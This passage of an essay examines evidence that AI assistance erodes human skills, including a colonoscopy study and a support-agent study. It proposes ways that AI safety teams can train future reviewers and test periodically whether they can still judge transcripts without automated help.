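Anthropic described the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Their experience makes the result more relevant to succession, because successors are often experienced people learning an unfamiliar task.

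Evidence that people lose skills they already have is weaker. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, identified only one study with direct evidence. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to help spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

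The share of patients in whom doctors found a growth that might become cancerous fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the patients were comparable, doctors missed such growths in roughly one more patient in every 17. The comparison covered 1,443 examinations, enough that chance is unlikely to explain the fall. But doctors and patients were not randomly assigned, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could account for some of it.

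The doctors seem to have got worse without their tool, while the support agents apparently improved. Feedback could explain the difference. An agent who copied a suggested reply saw at once how the customer reacted, but a doctor who overlooks a growth doesn't find out from the examination. The support agents who benefited were also mainly beginners, who had more to gain from an example and fewer habits to lose. A safety reviewer who approves transcripts that a system has already marked as harmless is more like the doctor.

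### How would a successor learn the job?

People often learn to judge hard cases by doing simpler ones first. On a safety team, these might include repairing a broken test, repeating an experiment or sorting flagged transcripts. These tasks teach well because people usually find out quickly whether they were right, which is one of the conditions for learning reliable judgment. Quick feedback also makes the tasks easy to automate. A team could therefore give its best training exercises to AI systems first and later find that nobody is ready for the harder work that remains.

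Cost will push managers to choose agents over junior employees. Even a junior employee who earned a fraction of the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its participants would cost several times as much as an agent. A manager who compares them on output alone will choose the agent. The junior may be able to replace Ana in three years, but that benefit won't appear in this year's results.

Automated research could also provide better practice than juniors have now. Anthropic's study produced 1,601 methods, and each agent had to describe its method before anyone knew whether it worked. A trainee could read a description, predict the score and check the prediction against the measured result, rather than against a mentor's opinion as in Chris Olah's exercise for developing research taste. Predicting scores would teach trainees only about failures that already have tests, but it would take very little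 of mentors' scarce time.

Teams could also make daily work more instructive. A new reviewer could record a verdict before seeing the system's, then discuss each disagreement. Shen and Tamkin found that people who used AI to understand their code as well as to write it scored better on a quiz. A trainee might therefore ask the system to explain a warning but still have to decide alone whether it is real.

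The support company found out by accident how its staff performed without their assistant. A safety team could test this deliberately by switching off its review system for a few days every quarter and giving its reviewers transcripts with planted flaws. If their scores fell from one quarter to the next, the team would know that they were losing the skill while someone who could teach it was still there.
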